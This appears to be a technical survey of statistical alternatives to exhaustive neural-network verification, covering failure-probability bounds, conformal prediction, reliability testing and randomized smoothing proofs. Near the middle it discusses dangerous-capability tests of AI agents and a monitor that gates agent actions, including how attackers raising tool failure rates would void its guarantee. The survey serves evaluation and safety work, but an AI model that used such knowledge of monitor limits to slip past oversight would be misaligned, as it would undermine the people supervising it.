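# Statistical and Probabilistic Guarantees in Place of Exhaustive Verification of Neural Networks

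## From checking every input to bounding the chance of failure

A neural network is a function, fitted to data by a computer, that turns an input, such as an image or a set of sensor readings, into an output, such as a label or a steering command. Engineers who want to use a network where mistakes cause harm need assurance about its behaviour on untested inputs. The strongest assurance is a proof that the network behaves correctly on every input in a stated set. Software can now produce such proofs for small networks with few inputs, but usually not for large networks, so researchers have developed statistical guarantees to use instead. These rest on a sample of inputs, or on assumptions about how inputs vary, and always include a probability.

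Correct behavior needs a definition that a computer can check. This is usually a property function s(x), a single score computed from the network's output on input x. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) defines a violation as an input for which s(x) is zero or more. Suppose an image classifier computes a score z_i(x) for each class i and assigns a photograph to class c. To check that small changes to the photograph don't change the label, one can set s(x) to the largest value of z_i(x) − z_c(x) over all the other classes i. This value is negative while class c has the highest score and reaches zero when another class ties with it.

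Exhaustive verification then checks whether the input set contains any x with s(x) ≥ 0. If the verifier finishes, it returns either a proof that no such input exists or a counterexample, an input that violates the property.

### Why the exhaustive answer is costly

The difficulty comes from the network's activation functions. The most common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. Fixing which ReLUs pass values through and which return zero reduces the network to a linear function, and checking a linear property of that function is easy. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. The paper's own algorithm delays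 the case-by-case search for as long as it can. Often, after it had fixed about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds it had derived along the way determined the states of the rest.

Reluplex was tested on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that has since become the standard example in the field. A prototype replaced a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder was distant and much slower. Reluplex took about 110 hours in total to prove this for 41 of the networks and timed out on the other four.

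Tools have improved a great deal since. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools in the annual competition each settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a time limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and VGG16, the largest image classifier in the competition, takes 150,528. Nobody can write down the set of all pictures of a pedestrian, so the image-classification benchmarks test only small changes around one given picture. The winning tool settled 129 of 200 such problems on the CIFAR-100 image set and 125 of 200 on two small vision transformers. The proposers had removed the easiest cases, so these shares understate what the tool can do on ordinary pictures. Difficulty depends on more than the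 size of the network. The same tool settled all 18 problems on VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but some of those problems let only a single pixel vary. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the same trade-off: formal methods are limited either in the number of neurons or in the number of input dimensions that may change.

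Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. Two of that year's entries, NNV and n2v, now include a statistical mode alongside their exact ones. NNV's developers say this mode scales better to large networks and inputs but offers only probabilistic guarantees.

### Three substitutes

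Randomized smoothing keeps the worst-case claim but confines it to the neighbourhood of a single input and establishes it by random sampling. The certifier replaces the network with a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the network gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. From a sample of noisy copies, the certifier computes a radius within which no change to the input, even one chosen by an attacker, can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. This claim can still be false, because the certifier has only estimated how often each class comes up; δ is the chance that its random sample misleads it in this way. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

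Another substitute is to bound how common violations are instead of analysing the worst case. The certifier chooses a probability distribution P over inputs, the sampled distribution, and bounds the failure probability, which is the chance that an input x drawn from P has s(x) ≥ 0. The certificate states that the failure probability is at most ε, and that the procedure used to establish this bound has a probability of at most δ of producing a false certificate. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, at most one input in ten thousand drawn from P violates the property, and if the certifier repeated the whole procedure many times, at most one certificate in a hundred would be false. Bensalem and colleagues point out that when P describes the demands a system meets in operation and a failure means a wrong classification, the failure probability is the probability of failure on demand used in the industrial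 safety standard IEC 61508. When failures are extremely rare, plain sampling finds none, so certifiers use methods such as multilevel splitting, which calculates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones.

Conformal prediction, the remaining substitute, can be used without specifying P. It uses the network's errors on past cases with known answers to put a margin around the network's next prediction, so that the true answer falls inside with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the miscoverage rate the user chooses. This guarantee requires the new case and the past ones to be exchangeable, which *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering of the data points. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled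 deck, although each card dealt changes the odds for the next. Camera frames recorded as night falls are not exchangeable, because a shuffled sequence would look different from the real one. The coverage probability is an average over past and new cases, so it is not guaranteed for any particular input.

### Whose randomness

Each of these guarantees contains a probability, and what matters most in reading one is where the randomness comes from.

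The certifier introduces some of the randomness. The noise in randomized smoothing comes from a random number generator, as do test points drawn uniformly from a box of allowed sensor values. The certifier knows these distributions exactly because they chose them. The bound δ can therefore be proved without assumptions about the world outside the computer, and a certifier who finds it too large can draw more samples to reduce it.

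Other randomness comes from the environment in which a system is used. Weather, traffic and users determine which inputs the system receives, and Q denotes the distribution of those inputs, called the deployment distribution. Nobody chooses Q or knows it completely. If P differs from Q, drawing more samples from P will not reduce the difference.

*Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) gives a method that draws no samples, so the only randomness is in the input. It assumes that the input has a known mean and covariance, and uses Chebyshev's inequality to construct an ellipsoid that contains the input with probability at least p. If an optimisation program then shows that the network maps the entire ellipsoid into a safe region, the output is safe with probability at least p. Because no unlucky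 sample can invalidate the certificate, δ is zero. The guarantee does depend on the assumption about the input, and a stronger assumption can make the region to check much smaller. For five inputs and p = 0.999, the Chebyshev ellipsoid reaches about 71 standard deviations from the mean. If the input is also known to be Gaussian, about 4.5 are enough.

Randomized smoothing, by contrast, has δ above zero but requires no assumption about Q. When a computer generates the test inputs, a bound on the failure probability needs no assumption about the world to hold for P, but it applies to deployment only to the extent that Q resembles P. If the test inputs are recorded data, their independence is also an assumption. Conformal prediction depends almost entirely on exchangeability, because both the past cases and the new one come from the world.

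### One failure in a billion

Suppose a network fails on an input drawn from P with probability one in a billion. An exhaustive verifier that runs to completion finds a failing input and reports the network unsafe. A tester who draws a million independent inputs from P sees no failure with probability (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 0.999. The tester would need about 693 million draws for a 50% chance of seeing at least one failure.

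Both results are correct, since the network has a counterexample and fails very rarely under P. How much the failure matters depends on facts that neither result includes. If deployment inputs follow P, a thousand devices that each process a million inputs a day will together average one failure a day. If failing inputs are a thousand times more common in deployment than under P, the average rises to a thousand failures a day, which nothing in the clean test run indicated. An attacker who has found a failing input can submit it every time.

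Real networks show the same gap. Webb and colleagues tested a small collision-detection network with six inputs and 500 properties. Exact methods had shown that 172 of the properties have counterexamples, but ten billion random inputs per property found none for eight of those 172. SobolBox, a tool in the 2025 competition, spreads test points evenly over the input set and then searches around the most extreme outputs. Its developer describes its "property holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound. On 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, the organisers marked 21 of its answers wrong when they required counterexamples to reproduce exactly on their hardware. Allowing a tolerance of one millionth raised the figure to 403. The additional errors involved violations so small that rounding could hide them, but an exact verifier must count those too.

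### Which answer for which use

Webb and colleagues argue that for most applications the probability of failure is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Training one that never errs is almost certainly infeasible, so a verifier that finished would most likely return a counterexample, which would do little to help the manufacturer decide whether the car is safe to sell. Most practical applications tolerate some risk, and a yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a network that fails once in a billion inputs from one that fails once in a hundred. Bensalem and colleagues also consider a faultless model unlikely in any real application, because failures of learned models are so easy to find.

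The ACAS Xu results lend this view some support. Katz and colleagues checked that the networks never rated "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the intruder was distant and slow, and found that 35 of them could. This behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. So after finding a counterexample, engineers may still need to discuss whether the behaviour is acceptable.

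Katz and colleagues nevertheless argue for worst-case proof, and their argument is strong for their application, collision avoidance. Earlier certification work in that area relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which they consider insufficient because a network responds to a continuous range of inputs and any finite set of encounters leaves gaps. By the arithmetic above, 1.5 million independent tests would miss a one-in-a-billion failure with probability 0.9985.

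Webb and colleagues concede that against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. The failing inputs may even have probability zero under P, in which case a perfectly accurate estimate of the failure probability is zero even though the attacker has a working counterexample.

The choice therefore depends largely on who or what selects the inputs. If an attacker does, only a worst-case guarantee is enough, which can come from an exhaustive verifier if the network is small enough and from randomized smoothing if it is not. If chance selects the inputs and the operator can accept a known failure rate, a bound on the failure probability is enough, provided that P is close to Q. Conformal coverage suits systems that continue to receive inputs like their past ones and can respond to uncertainty, for instance by slowing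 down when the margin around a prediction grows wide.

When a proof is computationally feasible, as it now is for ACAS Xu, there is little reason to accept a weaker guarantee. But proofs have a weakness, because many verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, while computers run them in rounded arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the boundary of a property can appear or vanish depending on the numerical details of how the network is run.

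## What a run of tests without failures proves

The tester who drew a million inputs from P and saw no failure still learned something about the network. A network that fails with probability p on an input drawn from P passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is greater than ε, that chance is smaller than (1 − ε)ⁿ. The certifier sets (1 − ε)ⁿ equal to δ, the accepted chance of a false certificate, and solves for ε:

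ε = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n

If ε = ln(1/δ)/n, a network with a failure probability above ε has less than a δ chance of passing all n tests. For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the upper bound on the failure probability at 95% confidence is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A million tests without a failure therefore support a bound of about three in a million. If the true failure probability is one in a billion, that bound is 3,000 times too high, but the tests alone can't justify a lower one.

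| Bound on the failure probability | Clean tests at 95% confidence | Clean tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests. Making the bound ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many tests, unless the certifier uses the rare-event methods described in a later section.

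Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means that if the system's failure rate were above the bound, a test run without failures would have at most a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of meeting the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which is the assessor's probability distribution over failure rates before testing.

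When some tests fail, the tester can use the Clopper-Pearson bound. This is the failure probability at which the chance of k or fewer failures in n tests is exactly δ. Statistical software computes it as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, and for k = 0 it reduces to the formula above. One failure among 29,956 tests raises the 95% bound from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.6 in 10,000, and getting back to 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,400 tests in total with no second failure. The tester has to fix n beforehand, because stopping when the results look good can raise the chance of a wrong bound above δ. If the network is retrained after a failure, the earlier passes no longer count, because they belong to a different network.

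### Why the number of inputs drops out

These formulas do not depend on how many inputs the network has. Each test passes or fails, and the calculation uses only the numbers of passes and failures, as it would for tosses of a biased coin. By contrast, a systematic search of a grid with ten points along each axis needs 10^d tests for d inputs, which is 100,000 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 10³⁰⁷² for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. For either network, 29,956 random tests without a failure give the same bound of 1 in 10,000.

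This guarantee is weaker than exhaustive verification because it concerns only how much probability the failing inputs have, not where they are. In high dimensions, a large region can have almost no probability. Suppose P is uniform over all pictures with 3,072 values, and the network fails whenever every value lies in the lower 99% of its range. The failing region spans nearly all of every axis, but its probability is 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 in 10¹⁴, so no feasible number of uniform tests would be likely to land in it.

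### One sample for every robustness threshold

The binomial bound covers one property chosen in advance. Someone assessing robustness usually wants to know more, such as how far an attacker must move an input to change its label, and how this distance varies with the network's confidence in that label. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri et al., 2025) answers this for all thresholds from a single sample.

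Their procedure passes each sampled image to a local robustness oracle, a program that estimates the distance from the image to the nearest one with a different label. Each image becomes a point in a plane, with robustness on one axis and confidence on the other. For a required distance ρ and a confidence level κ, the counterexamples are the images with robustness below ρ and confidence of at least κ, which fill one corner of the plane. Each choice of ρ and κ defines a corner like this. The sample has to be an ε-net, which means it contains at least one point from every corner whose probability is ε or more. A corner with no sampled point must then have probability below ε.

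How many images make an ε-net depends on the complexity of the family of regions. Learning theorists measure this by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset. For these corners it is 2, whatever the size of the images or the network. A sample of s images is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

s ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) × (ln(1/δ) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))).

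Blohm and colleagues assign half of δ to this condition and half to estimating how common confident images are. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, they need 989,534 images, about 21 times as many as the binomial formula requires for a single pair of thresholds.

The guarantee is narrower than the term "global robustness" suggests. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the following holds for every ρ and for every κ up to a limit: if the sample contains no counterexample, then among images from P with confidence of at least κ, the share with robustness below ρ is less than ε/p_min. Here p_min is the smallest share of images that must reach the confidence level, and it determines the limit on κ. Blohm and colleagues set it to 0.01 in the large runs, so testing nearly a million images without finding a counterexample guarantees that fewer than 1% of confident images fall short.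 Their smaller runs, with 31,635 images, give a bound of 5%. Neither bound establishes whether a particular image is robust.

The meaning of "robust" also depends on the oracle used. One oracle was projected gradient descent, an attack that follows the network's gradients towards a change of label. The attack can miss a closer counterexample, so a certificate built on it describes only resistance to that attack. Another, auto_LiRPA, proves a distance within which the label cannot change, but it took about four hours per run on a network of 1.7 million parameters, even with the smaller sample. Input dimension and network size don't affect the number of oracle calls, but they do affect how much computation each call needs.

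The team checked its certificates against held-out test images in 230 runs on 40 networks, and 211 runs agreed with the certificates. Several of the 19 exceptions came from the same split of the data. The likely reason is that the samples were validation images with added noise, not fresh draws from the distribution of the test images.

### The case against testing for ultra-high reliability

Aviation requires failure rates far below any in the table above, and two 1993 papers argued that testing cannot establish them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. At that rate, the first failure would take 1,141,550 years of testing on average with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. If the software processes ten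 inputs a second, its failure probability must not exceed 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. By the rule of three, establishing this would take about 10¹⁵ tests without a failure.

Reliability growth models extrapolate from the rate at which a program improves as engineers remove its bugs, but they can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as six bugs were removed. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

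Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. An observer with no prior knowledge of a program, who has watched it run for t hours without failure, should give it a 50% chance of running another t hours without failure. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of observation. Littlewood and Strigini also asked whether a good development process could make up for too little testing. If a method has succeeded in all n projects so far, an observer who started with no prior knowledge of it should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes this is 90%, which is far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

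Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that run slowly in service but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.32 years. A neural network with a computable property function and synthetic inputs resembles this case more than flight software did. At a thousandth of a second per input, a single computer can run 3 billion tests in 35 days. But at ten inputs a second, a failure probability of one in a billion per input still means one failure every three years on each device, and the aviation requirement is hundreds of thousands of times stricter.

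When test inputs have to come from the real world, testing can't be sped up in this way. Strigini (2021) quotes a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is at most about one per hundred million miles. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

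### What prior evidence can add

These arguments apply to testing alone, and the main reply is to add other evidence. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) starts from the probability that a program has no faults at all, which an assessor might support with proofs and the record of similar products. The prediction also depends on how often the program would fail if it does have faults. Since this rate is unknown, the paper uses the value that makes the final prediction worst. Very frequent failures would have shown up in testing, and very rare ones would hardly matter later, so the worst case lies in between.

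Even in that worst case, if the assessor gives a program a 50% chance of being fault-free and it then runs for a year without failure, the chance of another year without failure is above 80%, compared with 50% for Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer. With a prior of 90%, the chance is above 95%. The guaranteed figure falls back towards the prior as the forecast covers a longer period.

Webb and colleagues and Bensalem and colleagues both consider faultlessness unrealistic for neural networks, so this form of the argument suits simple programs better. In an approach called conservative Bayesian inference, Zhao and colleagues use a weaker belief, that the failure rate meets some engineering target with a stated probability, and again calculate with the least favourable prior that fits. By their formula, an assessor who wants to be 95% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in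 10,000, and already believes with probability 0.9 that it is at most 1 in 100,000, needs about 8,300 clean tests. If the prior belief is only 0.5, the number rises to about 32,700. This is more than the 29,956 required by the classical formula, although the two kinds of confidence differ in meaning.

So the method reduces the number of tests needed only if the assessor has good reasons for a strong belief. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues would base that belief partly on the safety monitors around the network. These monitors can be simple enough for conventional verification. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes bounds on generalisation error, derived from how engineers built, trained and verified the network. Zhao and colleagues accept that some reliability targets will stay out of reach.

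A pessimistic assumption can also make an assessment too optimistic. If an assessor assumes that faulty software fails on nearly every input, a handful of tests without failures will seem to prove the software perfect. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim and a particular set of observations. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), they add that coarse records can mislead in the same way. If a log records that a hazard alarm failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, an attempt to use the log cautiously may still give a dangerously optimistic result.

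A further assumption is that the tests are independent, and small departures from independence can matter a great deal. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use failure-free tests to derive bounds that account for the assessor's doubts about independence. Operators can also limit how much they risk on the early evidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose a staged roll-out, in which safe operation at one scale supports the decision to move to the next.

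### Risk over many uses

A bound on the failure rate per input is hard to interpret without knowing how often the network will be used. If each use fails independently with probability ε, the chance of at least one failure in m uses is 1 − (1 − ε)^m. With ε at 1 in 10,000, a network that runs 10,000 times has a 63% chance of failing at least once. Keeping that chance to 1% over the same number of runs requires an ε of about one in a million, which takes about three million tests without a failure to establish.

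The union bound does not require independence. The probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities, here mε. For a hundred uses at 1 in 10,000, the bound is 1%, while the exact figure under independence is 0.995%, so dropping the independence assumption barely raises the figure when mε is small. Once mε reaches 1, the bound is useless. The same rule applies to δ. If a certifier issues ten certificates at 99% confidence, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 10%.

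Dependence matters far more when harm requires several things to go wrong together. Three independent checks that each miss 1% of dangerous outputs would all miss a given dangerous output with probability 1 in a million. If the checks tend to miss the same outputs, the probability can be as high as 1 in 100. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs written by separate teams can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. When one program fails, that is a sign that the input is hard and that the next program may fail too.

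### Ten clean tests at each of four milestones

Multi-step use has an especially large effect in tests of dangerous capabilities, which check whether an AI agent could complete a harmful task. Complete successes are rare, so evaluators divide the task into milestones and start the agent several times from a prepared state before each one. A test is clean if the agent does not pass the milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied what a record of clean tests implies about an agent that can keep trying.

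One example uses published tests of two Gemini 1.0 models, each of which failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. The goal is to show with 97.5% confidence that the probability of completing all four milestones is at most 1%. After 40 failures in 40 runs, the success probability at every milestone could still be as high as 8.8%, because 0.912⁴⁰ is about 0.025. If any failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which has probability 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000, from a given starting point. B attempts contain B − 3 possible starting points, so by the union bound the risk is at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185.

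If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes across all its attempts, and the same forty tests certify only 10 attempts. The gap widens with scale. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need about 1,200 clean tests to certify a risk of 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts if every failure resets all progress, and about 16 million if no failure does.

Both results assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. The tests cannot show whether this is true. Suppose a hidden factor is present in a fraction r of campaigns, and every attempt succeeds with it and fails without it. Tests that each start a fresh campaign would show a success rate of r at each of two milestones. Multiplying these rates gives r² as the probability of completing both in two attempts, but the true probability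 is r.

### Combining the failure rates of an agent's tools

This problem arises at every step for software that supervises AI agents. An agent may redact one file, merge it with another and email the result, while the tools that detect and remove private data each fail sometimes. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that bounds the overall risk before it allows each action. An engineer first measures each tool's failure rate on labelled examples and calculates the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on that rate. The monitor then converts the agent's actions into a chain of logical ANDs and ORs, and searches for the pattern of dependence between failures that makes a leak most likely.

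In one example, an agent redacts a file, merges it with a second file and emails the result. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, redaction fails with probability 0.1, and the second file is sensitive with probability 0.2. If these events are independent, the merged file is sensitive with probability 27.2%. In the worst case, redaction fails only when the first file is sensitive and the second is not, and the probability rises to 0.1 + 0.2 = 30%. A monitor that blocks actions at 30% risk would therefore stop the email only under the second calculation. The difference grows when the agent runs the same redaction tool twice. If the two runs failed independently, the failure probability would drop from p to p², but a tool that overlooks a name once will overlook it again, so the probability remains p.

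The exact search doubles in size with each additional fact, so the monitor solves a simpler optimisation problem whose answer is never below the true worst case. Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the monitor on short sequences of shell commands with randomly generated failure rates. At a risk threshold of 20%, it blocked every violation without blocking any permissible action, and took about a fifth of a second on average. A simulation that assumed independence detected 60% of the violations.

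The method assumes that attackers cannot raise the tools' failure rates above the measured ones, and its guarantee does not hold if they can. Over a long sequence of actions that keeps merging files, the worst-case bound can also approach 100% even when each failure rate is tiny, and the monitor would then block harmless actions as well.

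## How randomized smoothing turns noise into a worst-case certificate

Randomized smoothing, like failure-free testing, counts the results of random trials. But here each trial uses a noisy copy of the same input, and a theorem converts the count into a distance within which no attack can succeed.

The method starts from a base classifier f, which can be any function that assigns a class to an input x. In symbols, the smoothed classifier g is

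g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + e) = c), where e ~ N(0, σ²I).

N(0, σ²I) means that each value in the input receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The classifier g is deterministic because it depends only on the exact probabilities of f's answers. In practice, a computer has to estimate those probabilities, which introduces randomness.

### The theorem

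Let pA be the probability that f gives the most likely class under noise, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns the same class for every input whose distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With only two classes, pB equals 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). The formula stays valid if a lower bound replaces pA and an upper bound replaces pB.

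The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks far too large for an exhaustive verifier. For a sense of scale, Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1.0 can alter one pixel by all 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet picture, the same change alters each value by about two-thirds of a level. The noise is much larger, with a typical length of about 194 on such a picture at σ = 0.5. One way to understand the method is that this noise drowns out the attacker's small change.

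### Why the worst case is a half-space

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Suppose an attacker adds v to the input x, so that the noisy copies cluster around x + v instead of x. Given that f returns A with probability pA around x, the proof must show that f still returns A with probability above one half around x + v. That probability depends on where in the input space f returns A, which pA does not determine. The proof therefore considers the worst case, which is the classifier that returns A least often around x + v among all classifiers with the same pA around x.

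Building it means choosing a region in which the classifier returns A. The region must have probability pA under the Gaussian centred on x and as little probability as possible under the Gaussian centred on x + v. A greedy method is to add points in increasing order of the ratio of the shifted density to the original one, so that points likely under the original Gaussian and unlikely under the shifted one come first, and to stop when the region has probability pA. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, proves that this method is optimal.

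For two Gaussians with the same σ, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of v, and it rises steadily in that direction. The points with the lowest ratios therefore fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to v. For the region to have probability pA, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. The attack moves the centre of the noise towards it by the length of v, written ‖v‖, so the worst-case probability of A falls to

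Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖v‖/σ).

This probability is above one half exactly when ‖v‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), so σΦ⁻¹(pA) is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. After an attack of length 1, even the least favourable classifier returns A with probability 0.63, and at length 1.16 the probability falls to one half. With more than two classes, the proof uses one half-space for A and another, on the far side, for the runner-up. The certified radius R is then the attack length at which their probabilities become equal.

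The classifier f could be the half-space classifier, so nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone. A particular network's true radius may be much larger. Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which g gives the same answer everywhere, yet the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. If f is a two-class linear classifier, however, g is identical to f and R is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

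Later in 2019, two groups published another proof, which does not use the least favourable classifier. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that if p(x) is the probability of some class under noise, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever f is. This value can fall for the leading class while it rises for the runner-up, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit. Dividing the initial gap, Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB), by this rate gives R again.

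### From noisy copies to a radius

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the certification algorithm estimates it. It runs f on a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in the original experiments, and takes the most common class as its guess. It then draws a new batch of 100,000 copies and counts how many receive the guessed class. The Clopper-Pearson method converts this count into a lower bound on pA that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the lower bound is above one half, the algorithm returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound); otherwise it abstains.

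The new batch is necessary because the class was chosen for appearing often in the first sample, so reusing that sample to estimate its probability would bias the estimate upward. A wrong guess rarely leads to a false certificate. If the guessed class is not the one g returns, its true probability is at most one half, so the lower bound exceeds one half with probability at most δ.

If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on pA at δ = 0.001 is about 0.99, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.16. The algorithm uses 1 − pA as its upper bound on pB, which simplifies the statistics but can make the radius much smaller than the theorem allows. For example, with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.6 and pB = 0.1, the theorem gives a radius of 0.38, while the algorithm gives 0.13.

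The number of samples also limits the certified radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is δ^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.81σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify, even for a classifier that always gives the same answer and so has an infinite true radius. Ten times as many copies raise the limit only to about 4.35σ. With 10,000 copies, which many later papers use to save computing time, the limit is about 3.20σ.

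### What the certificate guarantees

The certificate covers every change shorter than R, and *RRISE* (2026) stresses that the source of the change doesn't matter. The change may come from a faulty camera or from an attacker who knows the network and σ. The certifier doesn't need a probability distribution over attacks.

The guarantee applies to g, not f, so an operator who wants it has to deploy g, which again means classifying many noisy copies of each input and taking a vote. Cohen and colleagues give a prediction algorithm that returns a class other than g's with probability at most δ and abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

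An attacker can exploit these abstentions. Near the edge of the certified radius, the leading class may keep only a slim majority. In the example above, an attack of length 1 could reduce that class's probability to 0.63, and a vote of 100 copies would then abstain about three times in four. An attacker who stays within the radius may therefore be able to block an answer, but if the certificate is sound, the probability that any single vote returns a wrong answer is at most δ.

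A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable. If g mistakes a lorry for a bus, the certificate can guarantee that g makes the same mistake on every picture within the certified radius.

The remaining weakness is that a certificate can be false with probability up to δ. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that a lower rate would require far more samples. The paper proposes a network whose outputs cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes, which gives certificates without δ. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names such Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the two leading approaches to Euclidean robustness.

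The risk that sampling produces a false certificate is easy to reduce. Lowering δ, the upper limit on that risk, from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest possible radius with 100,000 copies from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and doubling the number of copies restores the original radius. The risk matters more when a system issues many certificates. At δ = 0.001, certifying 50,000 pictures could produce up to 50 false certificates on average.

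### From differential privacy to a tight bound

Other researchers had already tried voting over noisy copies of an input as a defence, but had not proved that it worked. Lecuyer and colleagues proved a guarantee for their version, PixelDP, using differential privacy, a theory developed to protect personal data. A differentially private procedure adds enough noise that a small change in its input can alter the probability of any output only slightly. When the input is an image instead of personal records, this limits how far an attacker can shift the class probabilities by making small changes to the pixels. They used PixelDP to train the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier.

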